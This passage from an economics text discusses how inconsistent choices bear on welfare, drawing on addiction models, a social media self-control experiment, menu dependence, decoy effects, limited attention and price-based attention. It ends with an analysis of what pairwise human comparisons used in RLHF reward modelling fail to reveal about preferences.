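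Behaviour doesn't clearly favour one account either. Many US soldiers who became addicted to heroin in Vietnam stopped after they returned home. Becker and Murphy attribute such addictions to the temporary stress of war, while Bernheim and Rangel suggest that veterans encountered fewer cues at home. Bernheim and Rangel also accept that addicts cut back when they expect prices to rise, since people in the cold mode plan ahead, so evidence of planning doesn't rule out mistakes.

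The accounts differ in which of the smoker's choices they would have an analyst discard.

| Account | What to discard | What is best for her on an evening with coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking is part of a plan | The $3 payment, unless it buys relief from craving | Smoking |
| Temptation is a cost | Nothing | Having no cigarettes in the house, or smoking if there are some |
| Cues trigger mistakes | The choice with coffee, if she was in the hot mode | Abstaining |

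They also lead to different policies. A tax on cigarettes can't stop someone in the hot mode from smoking, so it may only leave her poorer. Bernheim and Rangel find that such taxes can do harm even when people smoke too much, and that subsidising the drug would sometimes be better.

### An experiment on social media

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) collected both in-the-moment and advance choices from the same people. They recruited American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, and analysed data from the 1,933 who completed the study between March and July 2020. An app recorded how long each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants averaged 153 minutes a day. The researchers loosely call this social media use, although 44 of those minutes were in browsers.

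The researchers randomly assigned two treatments. One was a bonus of $2.50 for each hour by which people reduced their use over a three-week period, announced three weeks before it began. The other was a tool that let people set optional daily time limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. When time ran out, some people could extend it immediately, some had to wait up to 20 minutes, and some couldn't extend it at all.

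The bonus reduced use by 56 minutes a day while it lasted. People who had received it still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after it ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. This suggests that the apps are habit-forming.

Access to the limit-setting tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. Of the people offered the tool, 89 per cent at some point set limits tight enough to restrict their usual use, and 78 per cent still had such limits in the final weeks. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

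The experiment also tested Becker and Murphy's theory. Someone who takes habits into account should cut back as soon as she hears about the bonus, because a weaker habit will make the bonus easier to earn. Allcott and colleagues calculate that, before the bonus began, fully forward-looking people would have cut back by 16 minutes a day. Using data from the second half of the waiting period, they estimate that participants cut back by only about 2 minutes. Yet participants correctly predicted that the bonus would have lasting effects, so they seem to have known about the habit without acting on that knowledge.

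### Where the 31 per cent comes from

Allcott and colleagues conclude that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. This figure depends on a model, because no treatment reduced use by that much through self-control alone.

In the model, people judge in advance that an hour on the apps is worth a certain amount, but when the time comes they act as if it were worth more. The extra amount is temptation. Their use, x, also builds up a habit stock, s, from one three-week period to the next:

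sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ),

where ρ is the share of the habit that survives. The calculation has three steps.

1. In the first three weeks, access to limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day. The researchers assume that limits remove all temptation, so temptation must directly cause 24.3 minutes of use.
2. The lasting effects of the bonus show how strong the habit is. A reduction of 56 minutes in one period led to a reduction of 19 in the next, or 0.34 minutes for every minute. The further fall to 12 implies that ρ is about 0.3. A permanent extra minute of use therefore builds a habit that adds about 0.34/(1 − 0.3) = 0.49 minutes.
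3. Those additional minutes strengthen the habit too. The total is 24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + …, or 24.3/(1 − 0.49), which is about 48 minutes a day. That is 31 per cent of 153.

Half of the total is thus a projection of what would happen if people were free of temptation long enough for their habits to settle. It assumes that demand is linear, that people ignore the effect of today's use on tomorrow's habit, and that a habit fades in the same way whether a payment or a limit reduces use. The experiment gives some reason to doubt the last assumption. If habits faded under the limits, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the tool.

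The assumption that limits remove all temptation could make the 31 per cent estimate too low or too high. Many people extended their limits, so some temptation probably remained, which would make the estimate too low. Most of the researchers' alternative estimates are higher. But a limit set the day before may also block a conversation that the person would have been right to continue, and counting those minutes as temptation would make the estimate too high.

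The model also assumes that what people want in advance is the right measure of their welfare. It defines the extra value they place on the apps in the moment as temptation, so no result of the experiment could have shown that it was good judgement.

Without the model, the choices show that people want less time on these apps when they decide in advance than when the apps are in front of them. The size of the gap depends on the measure. If people had kept strictly to their limits, their initial phone use would have fallen by 53 minutes a day across all apps. Because people often extended their limits, use of the six main apps fell by only 22 minutes. Where the two sets of choices conflict, P* ranks neither more use nor less use above the other. The lasting effect of the bonus doesn't show which is better for the person, because a habit can also reflect beneficial learning or investment.

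Allcott and colleagues say that they can't do a full welfare analysis, because their data don't show whether a habit of using social media is pleasant or unpleasant in itself. After a longer break, people might enjoy the peace of mind or regret losing contact with friends. If habits are ignored, the loss from temptation is the area of a triangle. The limits had the same effect on use as a charge of $1.09 an hour would have had, so the loss is

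½ × (24.3/60) × $1.09 = $0.22 a day,

or $4.62 over three weeks. This is close to the $4.20 that people would give up for the tool, which is reassuring, although both figures reflect how people value the apps in advance.

### Should the choice made in advance win?

If precommitments always took priority over later choices, the smoker should abstain and the disputed minutes on social media would be overuse. The usual argument for giving them priority is that people choose better at a distance from temptation. But the smoker doesn't feel the craving the day before, so she may underestimate how much she will enjoy the cigarette or how miserable the evening will be without it. Becker and Murphy's claim that addicts would be unhappier if someone stopped them also counts against always giving precommitments priority.

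Bernheim's own standard makes this objection more serious. People may assume that they will feel tomorrow as they feel today, an error economists call projection bias. If the smoker makes this error when she pays the $3, she is wrong about a fact, and the analyst should discard her choice to pay instead of her choice to smoke.

The objection is weaker when the person has experienced both outcomes. The smoker has smoked for years and has tried many evenings without cigarettes. The social media users had less experience of going without, but they gained some during the study when their limits shut apps down, and most kept the limits. Their keeping the limits also makes it less likely that they set them only to please the researchers or because they misunderstood the tool, which are known problems with studies that offer a commitment only once.

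Some addicts also condemn their drug use when their craving is strongest. Bernheim and Rangel quote a description of a man who rushed out to find heroin while knowing that doing so was disastrous. His judgement can't be dismissed as that of someone too calm to understand the craving. However, it is a report rather than a choice, and he was severely addicted.

Reported well-being changed less in the experiment. People who received the bonus scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being, mostly because they could concentrate better. Neither treatment had a clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. So there is no sign that cutting back caused the misery one might expect from the objection, but the benefits over a few weeks were small.

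A choice made a few minutes ahead may be better evidence than one made either the day before or on the spot. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief based on the experiment, explain that this is the idea behind the delays some participants faced. Someone who reaches her limit and has to wait two minutes for more time already knows how her evening is going and who has sent her a message. If temptation fades quickly, she can also decide while feeling little of it. The smoker could similarly keep her cigarettes in a box that takes 20 minutes to open. If she still wanted one each time it opened, that would be some evidence that she isn't just reacting to the coffee, although a craving may last longer than 20 minutes.

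Giving priority to precommitments also does not help people who never make them. The control group repeatedly underestimated their future use, by about 6 minutes a day, and the model implies that participants underestimated temptation by a quarter. Someone who sets no limit may be content with her use or may not realise that she has a problem.

The smoker's payment therefore deserves more weight than her decision to smoke, because she knows both kinds of evening well and there is independent evidence that nicotine distorts the forecasts on which she acts. The fact that the payment came first would not be enough on its own. The case for the social media limits is weaker. The dopamine research that Bernheim and Rangel cite concerns drugs, so the case rests mainly on people's willingness to keep the limits.

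### Courts and legislatures

Governments have begun to act on the idea that social media is addictive. Allcott and colleagues report in their brief that in March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided in *K.G.M. v. Meta* that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently, and awarded $6 million in damages. It was the first of thousands of such cases to reach trial. New York's SAFE for Kids Act prohibits platforms from showing under-18s algorithmic feeds without a parent's consent. Australia passed a law in 2024 banning under-16s from major platforms, and by May 2026 at least 37 US states restricted phones in schools.

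Most of these measures concern children, but the experiment included only adults. Allcott and colleagues think children may be more prone to forming habits and less aware of their self-control problems. They add that adolescents may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them. If so, even a complete record of adolescents' advance choices would be a poor guide to their welfare, and the case for restrictions would have to rest on other evidence, such as effects on health or schoolwork.

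For adults, the brief favours tools that leave people free to change their minds, such as default limits they can adjust or turn off. It estimates the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year in the United States, but cites estimates that a single platform can provide benefits worth $50 billion to more than $300 billion. People can use a product more than they would like and still be much better off with it.

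Regulators who target features such as endless scrolling or autoplaying videos need to distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones. Both increase the time people spend on a platform. Allcott and colleagues propose calling a feature addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. Records of use don't show what people would choose in advance, so platforms or researchers would have to offer them the option of switching the feature off ahead of time.

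## What if the choice between two options depends on the rest of the menu?

A dinner guest is offered a fruit basket with one apple in it. She would like the apple, but taking the last one is rude, so she takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. This is called menu dependence: her choice between an apple and nothing depends on what else is on the menu. It violates the weak axiom and the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because adding a third option, the second apple, changes her choice between the first two.

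The example comes from *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993). Sen argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. The guest wants an apple and also wants to be polite, and both of her choices make sense given these two aims.

A third option can change what choosing one of the others means, as the second apple does. It can also give the chooser information, or affect what she notices and how hard the decision is. (Temptation, which led the smoker to pay for a smaller menu, is another reason the other options matter.) These causes can produce the same pattern of choices but have different implications for welfare.

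### When the menu changes what an act means

P* doesn't rank taking the apple against taking nothing, because the guest has chosen each when the other was available. An analyst could remove the conflict by describing the options more fully. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are then different options, and the guest ranks taking nothing above the first and below the second.

This description has a problem under Bernheim and Rangel's test, which hands the decision to somebody else. If the host puts the last apple on the guest's plate, she hasn't taken it and nobody can call her rude. So her refusal to take the last apple doesn't show whether she would be glad to receive it.

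In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) keep the simple descriptions and add the norm to the theory. They list the options that the norm forbids on each menu. Choices fit the theory if there is a relation R such that the person is willing to take x from a menu exactly when the norm permits x and x R y holds for every permitted y on that menu.

The only choice the norm forbids the guest is taking the last apple. When there is just one apple, taking nothing is her only permitted choice, so it reveals no preference. When there are two, the norm permits every option and she takes an apple, so an apple is at least as good for her as nothing. On this account, a host who gives her the last apple does not harm her.

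Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restriction on what the norm can forbid. An analyst could therefore claim that it forbids everything a person doesn't choose. That claim would fit any behaviour, so it would reveal nothing about welfare. To avoid this, the analyst needs independent evidence of the norm, such as what the guest does when alone in her kitchen.

### When the menu carries information

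In Sen's other example, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea. He would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered him a choice of tea or cocaine, because he would have learned something about the acquaintance from the offer of cocaine. Sen calls this the epistemic value of a menu.

Bossert and Suzumura explain the choices by separating what the visitor chooses from what he cares about. He likes tea in a cocaine-free home best, then staying at home, then tea in a home where people use cocaine, then cocaine itself. Suppose the first three are worth 10, 5 and 0 to him. If the invitation mentions only tea, he might think there is an 80 per cent chance that the home is cocaine-free. Going is then worth 8 on average, so he goes. If the host also offers cocaine, the visitor concludes that people use it there, so tea is worth 0 and he stays at home.

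If the acquaintance uses cocaine whether or not he offers it, the visitor is better informed when he refuses than when he accepts. His refusal is therefore the better guide to his welfare. If an acquaintance who offers only tea really has no cocaine, both choices are good for the visitor. An analyst who records the options as "tea", "cocaine" and "home" would miss the difference between these two cases.

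Bernheim and Rangel partly avoid the problem by defining a menu in terms of the information available to the chooser. An analyst who follows them can treat tea as a different option in each invitation, because the visitor learns more from one invitation than from the other. But the analyst has to know what the visitor learned from each.

### Decoys

Decoy experiments add an option that few people want, to see whether it changes how people choose between two others. Suppose one six-pack of beer, the target, is 80 cents cheaper than another but scores 20 points lower on quality. The decoy is a third six-pack that costs the same as the target and scores 10 points lower still. The target is clearly better than the decoy, but the other six-pack is not clearly better than the decoy, because it costs more.

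Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave choices of this kind to 153 business students, using cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets. They were testing a weaker condition than IIA, called regularity, which says that adding an option never makes people more likely to choose one that was already there. If every option on menu A is also on menu B, then for any x in A,

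Pr(x is chosen from A) ≥ Pr(x is chosen from B).

If a new small car takes most of its buyers from other small cars, buyers' choices violate IIA, because the ratio of those other cars' sales to van sales changes. The choices violate regularity only if the new car increases the share of buyers who choose some existing vehicle.

The students' choices violated regularity. One car's share rose from 44 per cent without a decoy to 66 per cent with one. The effect was much smaller when 93 of the students repeated the task two weeks later without decoys. The targets' average share fell from 56 per cent to 53 per cent. Huber and colleagues think the difference was small because many students repeated their earlier answers.

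Other researchers had already imagined violations of regularity, such as a diner who never orders the most expensive dish and so becomes willing to order a dish once the restaurant adds a more expensive one. That diner follows a rule about menus, like the guest with the apple, but the decoy effect can occur without such a rule. A decoy may make the target's weakness look smaller by stretching the range of quality, or students may settle on the target because it is easy to compare with the decoy. Neither explanation gives an analyst reason to think the target is better for the students. But Huber and colleagues also suggest that students who want to choose what others would choose may assume the decoy is popular, which might draw them towards the similar target. In that case, the decoy influences students because it seems to give them information about what others would choose.

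Later work found that the decoy effect depends heavily on how the options are presented. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 19 experiments, with samples of 68 to 681 people, in which people could taste the products, see them or judge them by something other than numbers. None showed a decoy effect. In one, people tasted cherry and grape drinks, and some also tasted a watered-down grape drink. The share choosing the normal grape drink fell from 53 to 39 per cent when the diluted one was available, although a difference that large could have arisen by chance.

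They then compared numbers and pictures directly. People chose between a 73 per cent chance of $197 and a 28 per cent chance of $516. The decoy was a 23 per cent chance of $507, which is worse than the second gamble in both probability and prize. When the probabilities were written as numbers, adding the decoy raised the second gamble's share from 14 to 28 per cent. When a shaded wheel showed the probabilities instead, the share was about a quarter with or without the decoy.

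An experiment with television sets had a similar result. When quality was shown as a numerical score, adding a low-quality set increased the share of people choosing a medium-quality one from 33 to 57 per cent. When people saw photographs of the screens instead, adding the low-quality set reduced the medium set's share from 53 to 35 per cent. A repeat with about 4,000 people again found a decoy effect with numbers, but no clear effect in either direction with photographs. Decoys may therefore matter more for insurance plans or phone contracts, which people often compare in tables of numbers, than for things they can see or taste.

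### Too many jams

A long menu can also discourage people from choosing anything. In an experiment reported in 2000, the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting stall in a California grocery store that displayed either 24 jams or six. The larger display attracted 60 per cent of passing shoppers and the smaller one 40 per cent. But only 3 per cent of those who stopped at the larger display bought a jar, compared with 30 per cent at the smaller one. For every 100 people who passed, about 12 bought jam from the small display and about two from the large one.

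Later studies haven't found that longer menus generally have this effect. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between studies. A 2015 meta-analysis by Alexander Chernev and colleagues found that longer menus were more likely to cause problems when the options were complex, the task was difficult or people were unsure what they liked.

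If a shopper buys from a small display of jams but not from a large one because choosing takes effort, both decisions may be good for her. Suppose a jar is worth $2 more to her than its price, but choosing among six jams takes $1 worth of effort and choosing among 24 takes $3 worth. She is right to buy from the small display and to walk away from the large one. She is $1 better off with the small display, even though the large one includes all the same jams. But a shopper who walks away because she mistakenly expects the choice to be difficult would be better off staying, and the sales record would look the same in both cases.

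### Why pairs can't reveal menu dependence

Suppose there are three options, but an analyst sees only choices between two of them at a time. In each of the following cases, these choices fit a ranking, but the top-ranked option is not chosen when all three are available. In the decoy case, A is the competitor and B is the target.

| Case | Ranking from pairs | Choice from all three |
|---|---|---|
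| Two apples | Nothing first, the apples tied | An apple |
| Invitation | Tea, home, cocaine | Home |
| Decoy | A, B, decoy | B |

Any two options appear together on only one two-option menu, so to detect menu dependence the analyst must also observe choices from a larger menu that contains both. More choices between pairs don't help. For example, a shopper's choices between one jam and nothing don't show what she would do when faced with 24 jams.

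Even when the analyst sees the larger menu, the choices may not show why they changed. In both the invitation and decoy cases, the chooser switches from the first option in the ranking to the second, but the third option clearly helps him make a better decision only in the invitation case.

### Working out what the chooser noticed

If the analyst knows that inattention is the cause, the change itself can be informative. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, developed the theory of limited attention that de Clippel and Rozen tested on incomplete data, in which a person takes the best of the options she notices. Write Γ(S) for the options she notices on menu S. The theory assumes that removing an overlooked option doesn't change what she notices:

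if x is on menu S but not in Γ(S), then Γ(S) = Γ(S without x).

This condition holds for someone who looks only at the first page of search results, since removing a result from the second page leaves the first unchanged. It also holds for someone who decides which options are worth the effort of inspecting, as long as she learns nothing about the options from the menu itself. The condition may therefore fail in cases like the invitation to tea.

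Choices can still reveal preferences if a person picks her favorite of the options she notices, and if removing an option she hasn't noticed doesn't change which others she notices. Under these assumptions, if she chooses x from a menu but chooses something else when only y is removed, she must have noticed y and preferred x to it. If removing an option from another menu shows that she prefers y to z, then she also prefers x to z, provided her preferences are transitive.

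In the decoy case, removing the decoy changes her choice from B to A, so she must have noticed the decoy and preferred B to it. That is expected, since B is better than the decoy in every respect. We still can't tell whether she prefers A or B. She may prefer B but notice it only when the decoy draws attention to it, or she may prefer A but overlook it when the decoy is there.

The same reasoning gives an absurd answer for the fruit basket. Removing one of the two apples changes the guest's choice from an apple to nothing, so the theory implies that she preferred the apple she took to the identical one beside it. The analyst has to rule out manners as the cause of the change before treating it as evidence about attention.

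The theory also reveals no preferences when choices satisfy the weak axiom, because the person may have noticed only the option she took. Choices from pairs have the same limitation, because removing the rejected option leaves only the one she took, so her choice can't change. Freer and Nosratabadi (2023), in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, applied the theory to experimental data and could not infer any preferences for 63 per cent of participants.

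They then added the assumption that people notice at least two options whenever two are available. This let them infer an average of nine of the 45 possible comparisons per person, about a third of what they would have inferred by assuming full attention. The assumption fitted the data almost as well as the original theory. It also means that choices from two-option menus reveal preferences again, because someone who notices both options must prefer the one she takes. But whether people do notice both can't be tested using those choices alone.

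### A case where P* reverses a preference

Masatlioglu and colleagues use a supermarket example to show how P* can go wrong when people overlook options. The store sells four products, x, y, z and t, in two aisles that hold two products each. x and y come in large boxes, so they can't share an aisle. The store fills the first aisle first, gives priority to y and z, and puts t there only if the other products leave room.

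A customer prefers t to x, x to z, and z to y. She visits only the first aisle and takes the product she likes best there. Some of her choices are as follows.

| Products on sale | Products in first aisle | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z, t | y, z | z |
| x, y, z | y, z | z |
| x, y, t | y, t | t |
| x, y | y | y |
| x, z, t | x, z | x |
| x, t | x, t | t |

The first four rows cover every menu that contains both x and y. She never chooses x from them, because y always pushes x into the second aisle. P* therefore ranks y above x, although she prefers x. This happens even if the analyst observes her choice from every possible menu, so missing data isn't the cause.

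The theory of limited attention gets this comparison right without using the floor plan. When all four products are on sale, removing y changes her choice from z to x, so she must have noticed y and preferred z to it. When x, z and t are on sale, removing z changes her choice from x to t, so she prefers x to z. She therefore prefers x to y.

However, the analyst can't use the theory to rank t, the consumer's favourite product, against any of the others. When the consumer takes t, removing another product doesn't change her choice, and when she takes something else, removing t doesn't change it either.

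### Does welfare analysis need a model of choice?

Bernheim and Rangel's framework is "model-free" because P* requires no theory of how people choose. In *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, Manzini and Mariotti argue for basing welfare judgements on a model when choices are inconsistent, but acknowledge that this approach also has problems.

The supermarket example supports the case for modeling how the customer decides. Under P*, the fact that she didn't buy x counts as evidence against x, which makes sense only if she knew x was available. An analyst who uses P* therefore relies on an assumption about her decision process, even without describing that process. P*'s caution doesn't prevent the error, because it still ranks the two options here and gets the ranking wrong.

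Bernheim and Rangel can reply that the customer misperceives the menu, and their framework allows analysts to correct for that. If store cameras show that the customer visits only the first aisle, the analyst can record her first choice as z from {y, z}. Correcting every menu this way shows that she takes t over x, x over z, and z over y, which is her complete ranking. The example is therefore a problem for P* when the analyst lacks information about attention. With that information, the analyst can learn more than by applying the theory of limited attention to her purchases alone.

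An analyst who has only the purchase record may not know that anything is wrong. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest eye-tracking and records of online browsing as possible evidence. They also propose using their theory first and a model-free method only for comparisons the theory leaves open. In the supermarket, applying the theory first would stop the analyst from ranking y above x.

The proposal by Masatlioglu and colleagues works only if their theory is true of the customer, and many models can fit the same choices. Suppose a customer chooses x from {x, y, z}, x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {x, z}. She may rank the options z, x, y from best to worst, but overlook z on the full menu and when only y and z are available. Or she may rank them x, y, z and overlook x when only x and z are available. Masatlioglu and colleagues therefore accept a comparison only if every explanation within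 their theory agrees on it. In this example, they can conclude only that she prefers x to y.

That precaution doesn't cover explanations outside the theory. The supermarket customer could make the same purchases while seeing every product, if their tastes depend on the menu. They might really prefer y when comparing it directly with x, and the theory of limited attention would then be wrong to rank x above y. Bernheim and Rangel's preference for a model-free criterion is understandable when economists have little evidence for choosing between such explanations.

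But a model can be judged on more than how well it fits the choices. *But Can't we Get the Same Thing with a Standard Model?* criticises economists who dismiss models of imperfect reasoning because some standard model can explain the same behaviour. It argues that these standard explanations often bring unwarranted "extra baggage" and should face a greater burden of proof. For example, an explanation in which tastes change whenever a product moves between aisles would need support beyond fitting the purchases. The store's floor plan and the customer's route through it provide that kind of support for limited attention.

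### When a higher price makes people stop looking

Economists usually observe changes in prices rather than in which products are available, and prices can affect attention too. In *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, Patel (2025) studies people who ignore a good if its price is above a personal threshold. There is evidence that some shoppers do this. In a survey experiment that Patel cites, a high price affected which smartphones half of the students considered.

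In the model, people with the same income and preferences but different thresholds choose whether to buy a single good or keep their money. Everyone notices the good when it is free. Demand falls as the price rises, both because some people stop noticing the good and because it eventually costs more than it is worth.

The aim is to calculate how much a price rise hurts each person. Patel measures the harm as the amount of income that, if taken away at the old price, would leave the person as badly off as the price rise does. Let the price rise from p₀ to p₁, and let p̄ be the lowest price at which nobody buys. Under the assumptions below, the losses are:

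- zero for people who weren't buying at p₀;
- p₁ − p₀ for people who still buy at p₁;
- p̄ − p₀ for people who stop buying.

This calculation requires two further assumptions. First, at every price, some people must still be attentive. These people stop buying only when the good is no longer worth its price, so p̄ measures what the good is worth to them and, since everyone has the same preferences, to everyone else. Second, the analyst must observe demand at every price from p₀ up to people's income, including prices above p₁.

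Patel's numerical example shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose a share 1 − p/3 of people buy at price p, so demand reaches zero at $3. When the price rises from $1 to $2, a third of people keep buying, a third stop, and a third don't buy at either price.

In the standard analysis, everyone pays attention and people value the good differently. Those who stop buying value it at between $1 and $2, so each loses less than the $1 price rise, and their average loss is 50 cents. Under price-based attention, the good is worth at least $3 to all of them. Each was gaining at least $2 when it cost $1, and loses all of that when they stop noticing the good. The average loss across the whole population is 50 cents in the standard analysis and at least $1 under price-based attention.

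The second figure is only a minimum because demand falls smoothly to zero. The last people to stop buying may have stopped paying attention rather than decided that $3 was too much, so the good could be worth more than $3. If a tenth of people were still buying just below $3 and all stopped at exactly $3, demand would be consistent with some people paying attention at every price. If the analyst also assumed this, they could put the good's value at $3.

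Price data alone can't show which analysis is right. Patel proves that the attention model can fit any demand pattern produced by a widely used class of standard models, in which tastes differ from person to person and willingness to pay doesn't depend on income. Varying the price therefore identifies the welfare loss only if the analyst already accepts the attention model, including its assumption that everyone values the good equally. In real markets, people probably differ in both tastes and attention.

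An experiment can provide more direct evidence. Raj Chetty and colleagues compared what shoppers bought when they saw the sales tax only at the register with what they bought when the displayed price included it. Shoppers bought less when the displayed price included the tax, which suggests that many had been overlooking it. The researchers treated choices made with the full price displayed as the better guide to welfare, in keeping with Bernheim and Rangel's approach.

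Patel's method instead estimates one person's loss partly from other people's choices. It uses those who keep buying at high prices to infer what the good was worth to those who stopped. Patel calls this philosophically unappealing and recommends checking the results with experiments where possible.

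## What do pairwise comparisons of AI answers leave unobserved?

Developers of AI assistants collect human choices on a large scale, mostly by having a person read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Choices from these two-answer menus can't reveal menu dependence, and they also leave out a good deal about people whose preferences don't depend on the menu.

### From a comparison to a trained model

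Most of these comparisons are used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes how the developer starts with a language model that has already learned to answer questions by imitating good examples, then takes four more steps.

1. The model writes two answers to a prompt, such as a request for advice on growing tomatoes.
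2. An annotator, who compares answers to produce training data, picks the better one.
3. The developer fits a reward model to many such comparisons. The reward model gives any answer a numerical score.
4. The developer trains the language model further, so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. A penalty stops it from drifting too far from the model it started as.

The third step usually relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

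Pr(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))].

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher should win 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores two points higher should win 88 per cent. The developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

The predictions depend only on differences between scores. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to the tomato question wouldn't change them, so the comparisons can't show whether either answer was good.

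In the ideal case, the fourth step multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's score and λ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If all the answers have the same score, the model doesn't change. A popular variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model, but uses the same Bradley–Terry formula.

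Annotators sometimes report more than which answer they prefer. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert shows an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude, and Chatbot Arena, a public website that lets people declare a tie. But he says that almost everyone reduces the data to a chosen and a rejected answer before training.

The data therefore cover only choices between two answers, from certain models to certain prompts, judged under one set of instructions. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, an early system, included pages of guidance on ranking answers as helpful, truthful and harmless. Lambert lists as an open question whether the choices people make at work under such instructions carry over to the product's eventual users.

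### A cycle that turns into a tie

Suppose annotators compare three answers, a, b and c, 100 times per pair. They prefer a to b 80 times, b to c 80 times, and c to a 80 times.

At the best fit, the formula predicts as many wins for each answer as it actually had. Answer a won 80 times against b and 20 times against c, so it won 100 of its 200 comparisons. Answers b and c also won 100 of 200 each. Only equal scores predict these totals. The reward model therefore gives each answer a 50% chance of winning in every pair, although annotators clearly favoured one answer in each.

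These choices conflict, which is different from a tie, where people would be as well off with one answer as with another. If all 300 choices came from one annotator, P* would leave the answers unranked, because she chose each answer over each of the others at least once. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this lack of ranking, because it gives every answer a score and any two scores can be compared.

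The tie also depends on the equal number of comparisons. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the method finds the scores whose predictions are closest to the observed shares, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If annotators compare a with b 300 times instead of 100, with the same 80 per cent result, the fitted scores are about 0.36 for a, 0 for c and −0.36 for b. The model now predicts that a will beat c 59 per cent of the time, although a loses to c 80 per cent of the time. The scores changed only because the developer collected more comparisons of one pair, while everyone's preferences stayed the same.

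A developer can check for this problem using pairs alone. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds around any loop must multiply to one, but here they are 4 to 1 at each step, so they multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Real data can fail such checks too. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, found a cyclic pattern in Chatbot Arena votes that was too large to be sampling noise and that no single score could represent.

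### One inconsistent person, or several who disagree?

If three answers differ in accuracy, clarity and tone, for example, a cycle in pairwise comparisons can come from one person whose choices conflict, or from people who each rank the answers consistently but disagree with one another.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | a | b | c |
| Clarity | b | c | a |
| Tone | c | a | b |

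An annotator who picks whichever answer is better on two of the three qualities will choose a over b, b over c and c over a every time. If instead a third of annotators care only about accuracy, a third only about clarity and a third only about tone, each has a consistent ranking, but their combined votes still form a cycle in which each winner gets 67 per cent.

If similar people judged all three pairs, disagreement alone can't explain the 80 per cent cycle, and some of the annotators must be choosing inconsistently. A person with a ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a". If every annotator had a ranking, the three shares would add up to at most 200 per cent, but here they add up to 240.

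Most comparisons don't form such a striking pattern. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators pick a over b. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that many different situations could produce this figure when the data are anonymous and annotators have to choose. Three of them are below.

| What is happening | How often one annotator, asked twice, gives different answers | How many would say "no preference" if they could |
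|---|---|---|
| 70% always prefer a and 30% always prefer b | Never | None |
| Everyone wavers, and picks a 70% of the time | 42% | None |
| 40% prefer a, and the rest see no difference and toss a coin | 30% | 60% |

These cases have very different implications for welfare. Giving everyone answer a would be worse for 30 per cent of people in the first case and for nobody in the third. In the second case, the conflict is within each person, and Bernheim and Rangel built their framework for that problem.

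More anonymous comparisons won't separate the three, since two annotators disagree 42 per cent of the time in each. Saravanan and colleagues prove that asking the same annotator twice measures the lasting disagreement between people, and that a "no preference" option measures the hidden ties. The developer needs both measurements. The researchers tested this only on artificial data, and their proof assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first. Real annotators may remember, as Huber and colleagues suspected of the students who repeated their decoy experiment.

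Developers would also have to keep and release each rater's answers. According to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), most datasets at the time either used a single rater or included only the combined verdict of several.

The comparisons also don't show how strongly each person prefers an answer. Suppose answer a is better for 60 people by 1 unit each, and b is better for 40 people by 5 units each. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, a wins 60 to 40, although b provides more total benefit, assuming it makes sense to add up benefits across people. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons when people's preferences differ. DPO instead favours answers with a high Borda count, a voting score that counts how often voters rank an answer above the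 alternatives, regardless of how strongly they prefer it.

### Two populations with identical comparisons

Now suppose that everyone is consistent, nobody is undecided, and the developer has unlimited data on every pair. Someone asks how to grow tomatoes. Answer 1 is two lines long, answer 2 is two pages, and answer 3 is half a page.

In population A, all six rankings of the three answers are equally common. In population B, people care only about length. Half want the answer as short as possible and rank the answers 1, 3, 2. The other half want as much detail as possible and rank them 2, 3, 1.

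| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Result of every pairwise comparison | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Share who would choose answer 3 from all three | One third | Nobody |
| Share for whom answer 3 is the worst | One third | Nobody |
| Share who get their favourite if offered answers 1 and 2 | Two thirds | Everyone |

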